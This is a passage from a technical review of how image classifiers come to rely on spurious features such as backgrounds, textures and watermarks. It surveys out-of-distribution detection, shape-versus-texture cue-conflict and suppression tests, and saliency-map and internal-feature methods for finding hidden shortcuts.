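Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limit. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. For Waterbirds, using photographs of empty lakes as outliers would probably help, but someone would have to know beforehand that the classifier uses the background.

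### Larger pretrained models

A network that has learned from many kinds of picture is more likely to represent the features that a narrow task leaves out. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this with DINOv3, a 2025 family of image networks. They left the networks unchanged and used a version of the Mahalanobis score with one average for all familiar images, so it needed no class labels. The AUROC rose with the size of the network on three hard tests, in which the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones:

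| Network | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

These large gains weaken the claim that good detection needs special training. But Barkley and colleagues tested unfamiliar classes in general, not images that share only a spurious feature with the familiar ones. A pretrained network may also have seen the supposedly unfamiliar objects during pretraining. Li, Lu and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for models whose pretraining data included the source of the OOD images. That is useful in practice, but such a benchmark can overstate how well a model would detect something new to it.

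Scale did not remove the problem in their own tests either. The largest network, a version of DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3), had an FPR95 of 45–56% on unfamiliar ImageNet objects, depending on the logit-based score, compared with 77–82% for ResNet-50. They also note that disagreement between models, used as a warning sign, tends to shrink as the familiar training data grow, whether or not unfamiliar inputs still exist.

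Higher accuracy on the known classes does little to make up for narrow features. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level reached by ordinary training, and declined slightly beyond that. No detector was best for every training method.

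### Generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so it can estimate p(x), how probable a picture is under that distribution. This seems closer to what is needed, but results with raw pixels have often been poor. In a comparison that Barkley and colleagues reproduce, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.091 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. It therefore rated a house number as more probable than a CIFAR-10 image about 91% of the time.

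Li, Lu and colleagues explain why even a perfect estimate of p(x) may not be enough. By Bayes' rule, the evidence that x is OOD depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and the numerator is unknown. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers spread around 0 and OOD inputs are numbers spread equally widely around 2. The correct model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD. A model centred far below 0 would describe the familiar inputs badly but detect the OOD inputs better, because it would rate larger numbers as less probable.

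Modelling a good network's features avoids some of the problems of modelling pixels. A small diffusion model that Barkley and colleagues trained on features from the large DINOv3 network scored 0.855 and 0.910 on the two ImageNet tests, almost the same as the simpler Mahalanobis score. The improvement seems to come mainly from the features rather than from modelling their distribution in more detail.

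### Class descriptions in language

A detector can use a model such as CLIP to compare a picture with the names or descriptions of the known classes. Zohrabi and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.984 for MCM and 0.986 for CMA, two detectors of this kind, on scenes without birds. SPROD, which uses no text, reached 0.990 with a CLIP image network. They also cite another evaluation in which MCM scored 0.903, so small differences between published results are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

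These detectors were not trained on Waterbirds, so they could not have learned the correlation in its training set, but they could have learned similar ones from pictures on the web. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes links between objects and backgrounds, such as zebras and grassland, as a major source of spurious correlations in such models. The CLIP model in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) had an accuracy of only 47.2% in the worst group of Waterbirds, and the one that Roder and Schweighofer tested also did poorly there. A high detection score doesn't show that a model ignores the background, because detecting that a lake has no bird on it is easier than telling what kind of bird is there.

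## How can one test which known features a model relies on?

To find out which features a model relies on, a tester has to change the features and see how the answers change, because the model's confidence doesn't show which features led to its answer. When the tester already suspects certain features, the most complete method is a factorial test, which measures the model's answers for every combination of those features.

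### Testing every combination

Let A and B be two features of a class, such as a waterbird's body and a water background. The tester prepares images with both features, with A only, with B only and with neither. The acceptance rate in each cell is the share of images that the model assigns to the class. If r₁₁, r₁₀, r₀₁ and r₀₀ are the rates in that order, the interaction is

I = (r₁₁ − r₀₁) − (r₁₀ − r₀₀)

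This is the effect of adding A when B is present, minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. Four invented models show how it separates the possible rules:

| Both | A only | B only | Neither | Interaction | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.89 | both needed |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | −0.90 | either suffices |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | A decides |
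| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | unclear |

In the first row, adding A raises acceptance by 0.93 if B is present but by 0.04 if B is absent. In the second row, adding A changes acceptance by 0.03 if B is present and by 0.93 if B is absent. With 100 separate images in each cell, the standard error of the interaction in the first row is about 0.035, so even a small test can tell these two rules apart.

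An interaction of zero doesn't identify a rule, so a tester should report all four rates. The model in the last row may follow A on half of the images and B on the other half, or it may treat every partial match as a borderline case. If all the cells use the same birds and backgrounds, as they can with pasted cut-outs, the tester can check this image by image.

The interaction describes which inputs the model accepts, not how it combines evidence internally. Suppose each feature adds 3 to a score and the model accepts any input that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, the model needs both features, and the interaction is 1. With a threshold of 1.5, either feature is enough, and the interaction is −1. The model adds the features in the same way in both cases, so a developer can switch from one rule to the other by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

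The main drawback of the full design is its size. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so testing 100 images per cell would take more than 100,000 images. If each feature can also contradict the class, as a land background does for a waterbird, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells.

For ten features, removing one at a time takes only 11 cells, but it can miss features that substitute for each other. For the model in the second row, removing either A or B lowers acceptance only from 0.98 to 0.95, but removing both lowers it to 0.02. Showing one feature at a time fails when a model requires two features together, because each looks useless alone. Removing each feature and each pair takes 56 cells and would reveal two features that substitute for each other, but not three.

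Making the test images can also be hard. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) tested backgrounds alone by covering the object with a white patch, and tested objects alone by replacing the background with white or with a texture. This only works if a picture has a separate object, which pictures of scenes and textures don't. White patches are also rare in training images, so a drop in accuracy may be partly due to the patch itself. Trying several replacements, as the study did for backgrounds, helps to separate the effect of the replacement from the effect of removing the feature.

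### Cue conflict

Most published tests measure only part of the full design. A cue-conflict test combines a feature of one class with a feature of another and records which class the model chooses. (The five-legged dogs of VLMBias are a similar test, with the visible number of legs in conflict with the usual one.)

The best-known example concerns shape and texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues studied how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects. CNNs, such as ResNet-50, apply small filters across the whole image, and many researchers had assumed that they build up from edges to object shapes. CNNs do much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which suggests that they depend on texture, but they might fail only because such pictures look very different from the photographs used in training.

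Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that still had natural-looking textures. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. For manufactured objects, the "texture" was a picture crowded with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer to combine each chosen photograph with a texture, keeping the photograph's layout and the texture's surface patterns.

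They made 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and left out the 80 in which the two categories were the same. If nₛ is the number of answers that name the shape category and nₜ the number that name the texture category, the measure is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Answers that name neither the shape category nor the texture category don't count. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by local texture.

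The researchers did not claim that this was a fixed property of CNNs. The same type of network had a shape bias of 81% after training on images whose original textures they had replaced with the styles of paintings. Two findings in their paper are also reasons for caution about the test. Many of the combined images were hard for both people and networks to recognise, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker when the researchers filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture.

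### Are the two cues equally strong?

A model's choice between a strong cue and a weak one is little evidence of which kind of cue it generally prefers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that style transfer neither separates shape from texture nor balances them. If it separated them, networks' recognition of stylised shapes should correlate across classes with their recognition of silhouettes and outlines, and their recognition of stylised textures should not. The shape results correlated with the outlines but not the silhouettes, and the texture results also correlated with the shape measures, so the stylised textures evidently still contained some shape information.

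The balance between shape and texture varies from image to image. In one with a keyboard's shape and an elephant's texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both categories, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. The CNNs, choosing from all of ImageNet's classes, did better on texture, naming the texture category in 21% of cases and the shape category in 4%.

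Networks probably favour texture over shape partly because the texture in the test images covers the whole picture, including the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this by masking everything outside the object. Some objects in the original set are incomplete, such as a knife without its tip. Removing those images alone made no significant difference, but when the researchers also masked the background, the preference for shape rose by 8.5%. This fits the earlier finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks favour whichever feature takes up more of the image.

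Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed outlines of the 16 categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape. That could explain a gap of a few points between people and networks, but hardly one of more than 50 points.

### The ratio and the restricted labels

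Kim and colleagues also object to the formula for shape bias. A model that names the shape category in 8% of images and the texture category in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that names them in 80% and 20%, even though the first model barely recognises either cue. Shape bias can also increase because a model got worse at recognising textures, without getting any better at recognising shapes.

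Their remaining objection is that the test considers only a small set of labels. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" isn't on the list, the test counts the answer as "cat". This matters less for the original claim than the other objections do. In Kim and colleagues' own measurements, ResNet-50's shape bias was 22% with the restricted labels and 18–19% with the full set, so it favoured texture either way.

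### A test with separate cues

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. Ten of its 20 classes have distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the other ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries. Each class has 300 images. For a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so no outline remains.

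The score depends on the rank r of the correct class among all the classes the network knows:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

An image adds 1 to the sum if the network ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The test measures sensitivity to shape and texture separately, so it distinguishes a model that recognises both from one that recognises neither.

The new images are much clearer than the old ones. The table below gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answers and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

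| | Old images, shape | Old images, texture | New images, shape | New images, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, correct | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| People, agreement | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| CNNs, correct | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

On these images, a standard ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.563 to shape and 0.568 to texture, so the strong preference for texture disappeared. Larger pretrained models did better on shape than on texture in both families that Kim and colleagues tested, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2.

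The new scores also show that a network can have a high shape bias on the old ratio without having become better at recognising shapes. One ResNet-50, trained to resist large adversarial changes, had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images. But on the new images its sensitivity to shape was only 0.43, lower than that of the standard network, and its sensitivity to texture had fallen to 0.50.

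REFINED-BIAS uses only classes for which either shape or texture is especially distinctive, so good scores for strawberry texture and hourglass shape don't show which feature a network uses for a cat, where both are informative. When Kim and colleagues included less distinctive classes, the test no longer detected the effect of training methods designed to promote shape. And since no image contains both cues, the test measures how well a network can use each one alone, not which one it follows when they disagree.

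A feature can be useful alone even if it isn't the most telling one for a class. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) reduced images to a single feature and asked people to name the class. In a set of 17 classes chosen for their distinctive colours, people identified 32.3% of images from shape alone, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

### Feature suppression

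Burgert and colleagues asked instead how much accuracy a model loses when an ordinary photograph lacks one of its features. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the contours of an eye or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
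- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The results below are relative accuracies, or accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent CNN, and the CLIP model uses a vision transformer, a network that compares patches from across the image.

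| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was disrupted, compared with 76% for people when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and mostly rely on local shape. They suggest that the earlier test may have measured this reliance too, since its textures also contained local shapes. For example, a picture crowded with bottles contains many bottle contours. Part of the dispute is therefore about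 how to distinguish local shape from texture.

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. In further tests, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Even within ImageNet, the general pattern of depending more on local shape than on texture did not hold for 12% of classes.

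Burgert and colleagues also removed two features at once, which tests more of the possible feature combinations. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and recognised almost nothing from colour alone.

### How much damage does each change do?

The 80% and 28% figures are directly comparable only if the two alterations were equally severe, and they weren't. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods with measures of fine detail for texture and edge structure for shape. A bilateral filter of nearly the same strength left 52% of the texture, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both features could lose more accuracy from the shuffling because it removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

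Shuffling also adds artificial edges around every piece of the image. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the borders of an 8 × 8 grid onto unshuffled photographs. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.540 on these images and 0.069 on shuffled ones. The borders alone therefore lower the score a lot, but they don't explain the whole loss.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to put the two kinds of damage on a common scale in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They note that simple image measures are a poor guide to how much recognisable content is left. For instance, moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measures but doesn't make the object harder to identify.

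Their scale measures how well the categories remain separated. They describe every image by a fixed set of simple statistics about its patterns at different scales and positions. In that description, J is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, so a large J means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage done by an alteration is

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

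If J falls from 2 to 1.2, for example, the SDI is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the image, both at many strengths, and compared the effects at similar SDI values. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. By this test, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

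The calibration may not be what reversed the result, because warping also replaced shuffling and Gaussian blur replaced the bilateral filter. At one representative setting of each, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept only 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Three of the other four CNNs also lost more accuracy from blur at those settings. Blur reduced one of the shape measures to 57% of its original value, so it doesn't change only texture. Two alterations with the same SDI may still destroy different amounts of what a network uses, because the network doesn't use the simple statistics on which the scale is based. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models, data and statistics they used.

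After the recalibration, the claim that CNNs depend more on local shape than on texture no longer has clear support, but neither does its opposite. Comparisons between models under the same alteration are safer, because every model is tested on identical images. The standard ResNet-50 performs much worse on shuffled pieces than people or newer models do, although the artificial edges may account for some of that gap. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that vision transformers generally withstood both alterations better than CNNs. At the representative settings, the transformers kept an average of 83.6% of their accuracy under blur, compared with 68.3% for CNNs.

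### Which feature wins, and which is needed?

Even with perfectly balanced images, cue conflict and suppression could rank two features differently. Suppose that a network adds 4 to a class's score for a matching texture and 3 for a matching shape, then chooses the class with the highest score. A cat with elephant skin scores 3 for "cat" from its shape and 4 for "elephant" from its texture. The network always chooses the texture's class in these conflicts, so its shape bias is zero. But if someone suppresses the fur texture in an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still scores 3 and no other class scores higher. The network can therefore recognise the cat without its texture, or without its shape if the texture is intact.

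If the same network accepted a class only when the score reached 5, it would need both features to recognise a cat and would reject the cat with elephant skin altogether. So ResNet-50's choice of the texture category in 78% of its shape-or-texture answers is compatible with its keeping 80% of its accuracy on photographs with weakened texture. The original finding holds for the images Geirhos and colleagues used, but it doesn't establish that these networks need texture, or ignore shape, when they classify ordinary photographs.

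The tests support different conclusions about a feature A and another feature B:

| Test | What a clear result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | A outweighs B at the strengths shown | whether the model needs A when both agree |
| Suppression of A | the model needs A, if accuracy falls and the alteration did no other damage | whether the model uses A, if accuracy holds because B is enough |
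| A shown alone | A is enough for recognition | whether the model uses A when B is also present |
| Every combination | which rule the model follows for A and B | the effect of any feature that the test didn't vary |

For a model in use, the full design also measures how often partial matches cause each of two errors, which a shape bias does not. If A is the core feature and B is spurious, the share of B-only images that the model accepts is its error rate on impostors, and the share of A-only images that it rejects is its error rate on unusual members of the class.

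## How can one find a feature that nobody thought to test?

The tests in the last section only cover features that someone has thought to change, such as the background or the texture. But a network can also rely on details that people overlook. To find these, researchers usually start from the trained network and work back to what its answers depend on.

### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how strongly it influences the classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write as

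E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the score of a class. To make the map, one runs the image through the network and records the score for, say, "waterbird". One then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change that score. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it varies the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. If raising a pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. The map is bright where the gradient is large.

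The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, which isn't the same as how much each feature contributes to the score. Suppose the score is 4x₁ + x₂, where x₁ measures water and x₂ a waterbird's body. The gradient is (4, 1) for every image, even one without any water. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this, so an image with a body but no water gets (0, 1).

Features that can replace each other are harder to find. Suppose the score is min(1, x₁ + x₂), so either feature is enough, and both equal 1. A small change in either one leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank. Occlusion, which covers one feature at a time, also gives zero for both. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a path from an empty baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. Here both gradients are 1 on the first half of the path and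 0 on the second, so each feature gets 0.5, and the two add up to the score.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Each map covers one answer, so finding a classifier's habits takes many maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. The researchers made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the classifier and divides all of it among the pixels.

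On some horse pictures, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed this small piece of text, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but barely changed the network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

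Since nobody can study thousands of maps by eye, Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps into clusters. For the older classifier's horse pictures, it found four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide pictures.

The researchers already knew about the tag by then, so a discovery about the neural network is better evidence for the method. The researchers had padded the borders of the images because the network needed square ones. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

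The horse result also shows a weakness of SpRAy, which split one cue into two clusters. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that clustering saliency maps mostly groups them by position. If a watermark appeared in different corners of different images, clustering would probably split it into several groups that seem unrelated.

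### Averaging over named parts

Hinns and Martens instead add up the maps by what each region shows. A segmentation model, which outlines objects and their parts, marks regions such as "eyes" or "mane" in each image. If Aₚ is the map's value at pixel p, and region i contains Zᵢ pixels, the region's mean attribution is

āᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) · Σ Aₚ, summed over the pixels p in region i

A Segment Attribution Table lists every region of an image, ranked by the size of this mean. Averaging the tables over many images shows which parts matter most for a class, wherever they appear.

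The method of averaging affects whether a rare cue stands out. In one of Hinns and Martens's experiments, the average was 0.0135 for a watermark and 0.0051 for a horse's or zebra's mane. If only a fifth of the images had a watermark and the others counted as zero, the watermark's average would fall to 0.0027, below the average for a mane visible in every image. Hinns and Martens therefore also report averages over only the images that contain the part.

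To test the tables' sensitivity, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put watermarks on a varying share of the zebra pictures. They then compared each network's accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with watermarks added to the zebras. The two accuracies stayed close until more than 25% of the training zebras were marked. The gap was 3.6 points at 25% and eventually reached 50 points, when the network used only the watermark. The tables gave a clear signal once about 15% of the training zebras were marked.

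This result is promising, but the accuracy comparison was not sensitive. A zebra still has stripes after the watermark is removed, so a network that uses both cues can lose little accuracy. Adding the watermark to horses might have revealed the shortcut earlier. The researchers had also put "watermark" on the list of twelve parts for the segmentation model to find. The experiment therefore shows that the tables can measure a cue someone has named, but it is weaker evidence that they can help find one nobody has thought of.

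A second experiment came closer to a real search. Hinns and Martens compared two networks trained on photographs of actions. The first network's photographs mostly showed each action in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls. The second was also trained on photographs of the actions in other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network gave more weight to the person. But the person ranked first in only one of the six combinations of network and action, so both networks still seemed to rely heavily on the surroundings.

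### Comparing the maps of three models

Some cues have no name that a segmentation model could use. A network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares three models:

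- the model under test, which may have learned a shortcut
- a baseline model for the same task, trained on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across the classes
- a model trained to predict the attribute itself, such as sex

OSCAR divides every saliency map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then asks whether the tested model ranks the regions like the attribute model does, beyond any similarity that both have to the baseline. The measure is a partial correlation. With T for the tested model, A for the attribute model and B for the baseline, it equals

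(r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

where r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. If r_TB is 0.6 and r_AB is 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 between T and A gives a partial correlation of zero, since the baseline accounts for all of it. A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.72.

Achara and colleagues tested this on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. The face classifier had to recognise blond hair, and its 10,000 training images included only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. With ResNet50 models, the partial correlation was 0.96–0.97 for faces, 0.90–0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As they added mismatched examples to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces.

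They also used the maps to modify the trained face classifier, weakening the internal regions linked to gender and strengthening those linked to hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but averaged only 21.1% when they used scrambled versions of the maps. This is good evidence that the maps had identified regions that mattered. For X-rays, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to only 30.3% with ResNet50 and slightly lowered it with another network, so the location of that shortcut is much less certain.

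OSCAR can find an unknown visual cue, but someone has to suspect the attribute behind it and have labels for that attribute. The images also have to be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the face or body in every image. OSCAR would therefore be of little use for horses photographed from every angle.

### Objections to saliency maps

All these methods depend on the maps being faithful to the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down until no trained weights remained. A map that explains what the network has learned should change. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, OSCAR's default method, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced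 almost the same maps throughout. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the map's values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still see the outline of the bird. Both methods multiply by the input, which copies some of the picture's structure into the map, so a map can look convincing whatever the network has learned.

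Later studies defended some of the methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation passed. Papers on newer methods sometimes include the check, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for its own maps, which changed substantially. A map that passes depends on the weights but may still be wrong, and there is usually no correct map to compare it with.

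A map also shows where a cue is, but not what it is. Naming the region helps only partly. Hinns and Martens varied the text of their watermarks but kept the colour and size the same, so a network that relied on "watermark" may have responded to a patch of a certain colour. One would have to change the colour and the text separately to tell which mattered.

Some cues aren't confined to one part of an image. The compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied can cover a whole image, so a map of their influence might highlight everything or nothing. OSCAR partly addresses this problem, because it showed a strong correlation for X-rays even though the contributing regions were widely spread. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the cue, but they caution that the model may not work the way this human explanation suggests. They also can't rule out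 a local cue, since the disease appears in different places in different patients.

### Clusters of errors

A search can also start from the classifier's mistakes. Someone runs the classifier on labelled images, groups the images by similarity, and looks for groups with unusually many errors. They then inspect those groups to see what the images have in common. This can work for a cue that affects the whole image, such as a colour cast, as well as for one in a specific place, such as a tag.

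The 2019 Waterbirds network had 60% accuracy in its worst group, waterbirds on land. A new set of 4,795 images with the same mix as the training data would include 56 such images, and the network would misclassify about 22 of them. Someone who saw these 22 images together would probably notice the trees in the background.

The method fails if the data contain no exceptions. In the version of Waterbirds where every bird matches its background, a network that uses only the background makes no errors to cluster. When a cluster does appear, the property its images share may not be the cause of the errors. For example, birds in woods may also be darker or partly hidden by branches.

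OSCAR averages over a whole dataset, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only some images. Error clusters could complement it. Achara and colleagues suggest combining OSCAR with slice discovery, which searches for such subsets of images.

### Inspecting internal features

Errors aren't necessary if one can look for suspicious features in the network itself. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the network they inspected, a class's logit is a weighted sum of 2,048 internal features plus a constant. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the combinations of these weighted features that vary most across its training images. This splits the logit into

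f(x) = Σ αₗ(x) + constant

where αₗ(x) is what component l contributes for image x. One component for "hummingbird" turned out to respond to bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

To learn what a component responds to, a person looked at the five training images in which it contributed most. The person also saw a synthetic image, which a program made by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase the component's contribution. With an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so the researchers used an adversarially trained one. If the synthetic image showed a feeder without a bird and the network still confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder was a strong suspect. (The person saw Grad-CAM maps too, so this route doesn't avoid maps entirely.)

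Neuhaus and colleagues showed a person only the ten components per class whose synthetic images got the most confident classifications. Labelling all the classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the suspected cue but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers, including some not used in the search, labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even some that showed bees on the feeders, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Because the researchers had used the components to find these photographs, the results show that a feeder can trigger the label, but not how often it would in a typical photograph of a feeder.

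These results date from 2022, and the method finds only features that a person can recognise in a handful of pictures. A person probably couldn't recognise a component that responded to compression this way. A 2025 method by Kuhn and colleagues extends the general approach to vision transformers, finding and suppressing shortcut features without needing labels for them (cited in Wang and Lu, 2026, *Inference Dynamics*).

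### When a removed cue still has an effect

Removing a suspected cue is the obvious way to check it, but the result depends on where one removes it. Wang and Lu began with pairs of images that differed only in one cue, such as the background of a bird. They kept a pair only if removing the cue from the image lowered the score of the predicted class by at least 0.5. They then ran the original image through the network and, at one layer, replaced the internal features at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue. The share of the cue's effect that this removed is

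W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose a waterbird image scores 6 with its water background and 2 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, W is 0.9. If replacement at a late layer lowers it to 5.6, W is 0.1, because information about the water has already spread to other parts of the network.

Wang and Lu count a cue as locked in once W stays at or below 0.2 for three successive tested layers. On Waterbirds and a similar dataset of cars, 86–93% of the pairs showed lock-in, typically 57–66% of the way through the network. Some lock-in is unavoidable in a standard vision transformer, because the network takes its answer from a separate summary token that the replacement never touches, so W must reach zero by the last layer. The finding is more informative for ResNet-50, which has no such token and showed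 lock-in about as often.

The experiment shows that removing a cue from its original place inside the network can come too late to have an effect. A tester who blanks out the tag's location in a late layer and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the network ignored the tag. Despite the study's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, the experiment doesn't show that deleting a cue from the picture itself is useless, because every pair was chosen for the effect of that deletion.

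The effect of deleting a cue from the image also depends on what replaces it. For Waterbirds, Wang and Lu replaced each background with one of the opposite kind. The drop in a waterbird's score therefore reflects both the removal of water and the addition of land, and a neutral background might have lowered the score less.

### When a suspected feature counts as used

Finding information about a feature inside a network is also not enough to show that the network relies on it. In Achara and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier could read gender from the biased face model's internal features with an AUROC of 0.982, and from those of a baseline model trained on balanced data with an AUROC of 0.972. Yet the baseline model did far better in its worst group.

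Maps, clusters and components therefore only suggest which features a classifier might use. To confirm that it uses one, a tester has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. The tester should measure the class score as well as the label, because a feature can raise the score without changing the label. If removing the feature has no effect because another takes its place, the tester can still add it to an image of another class, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they added the tag to an image of a Ferrari.

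## Can training remove reliance on a spurious feature?

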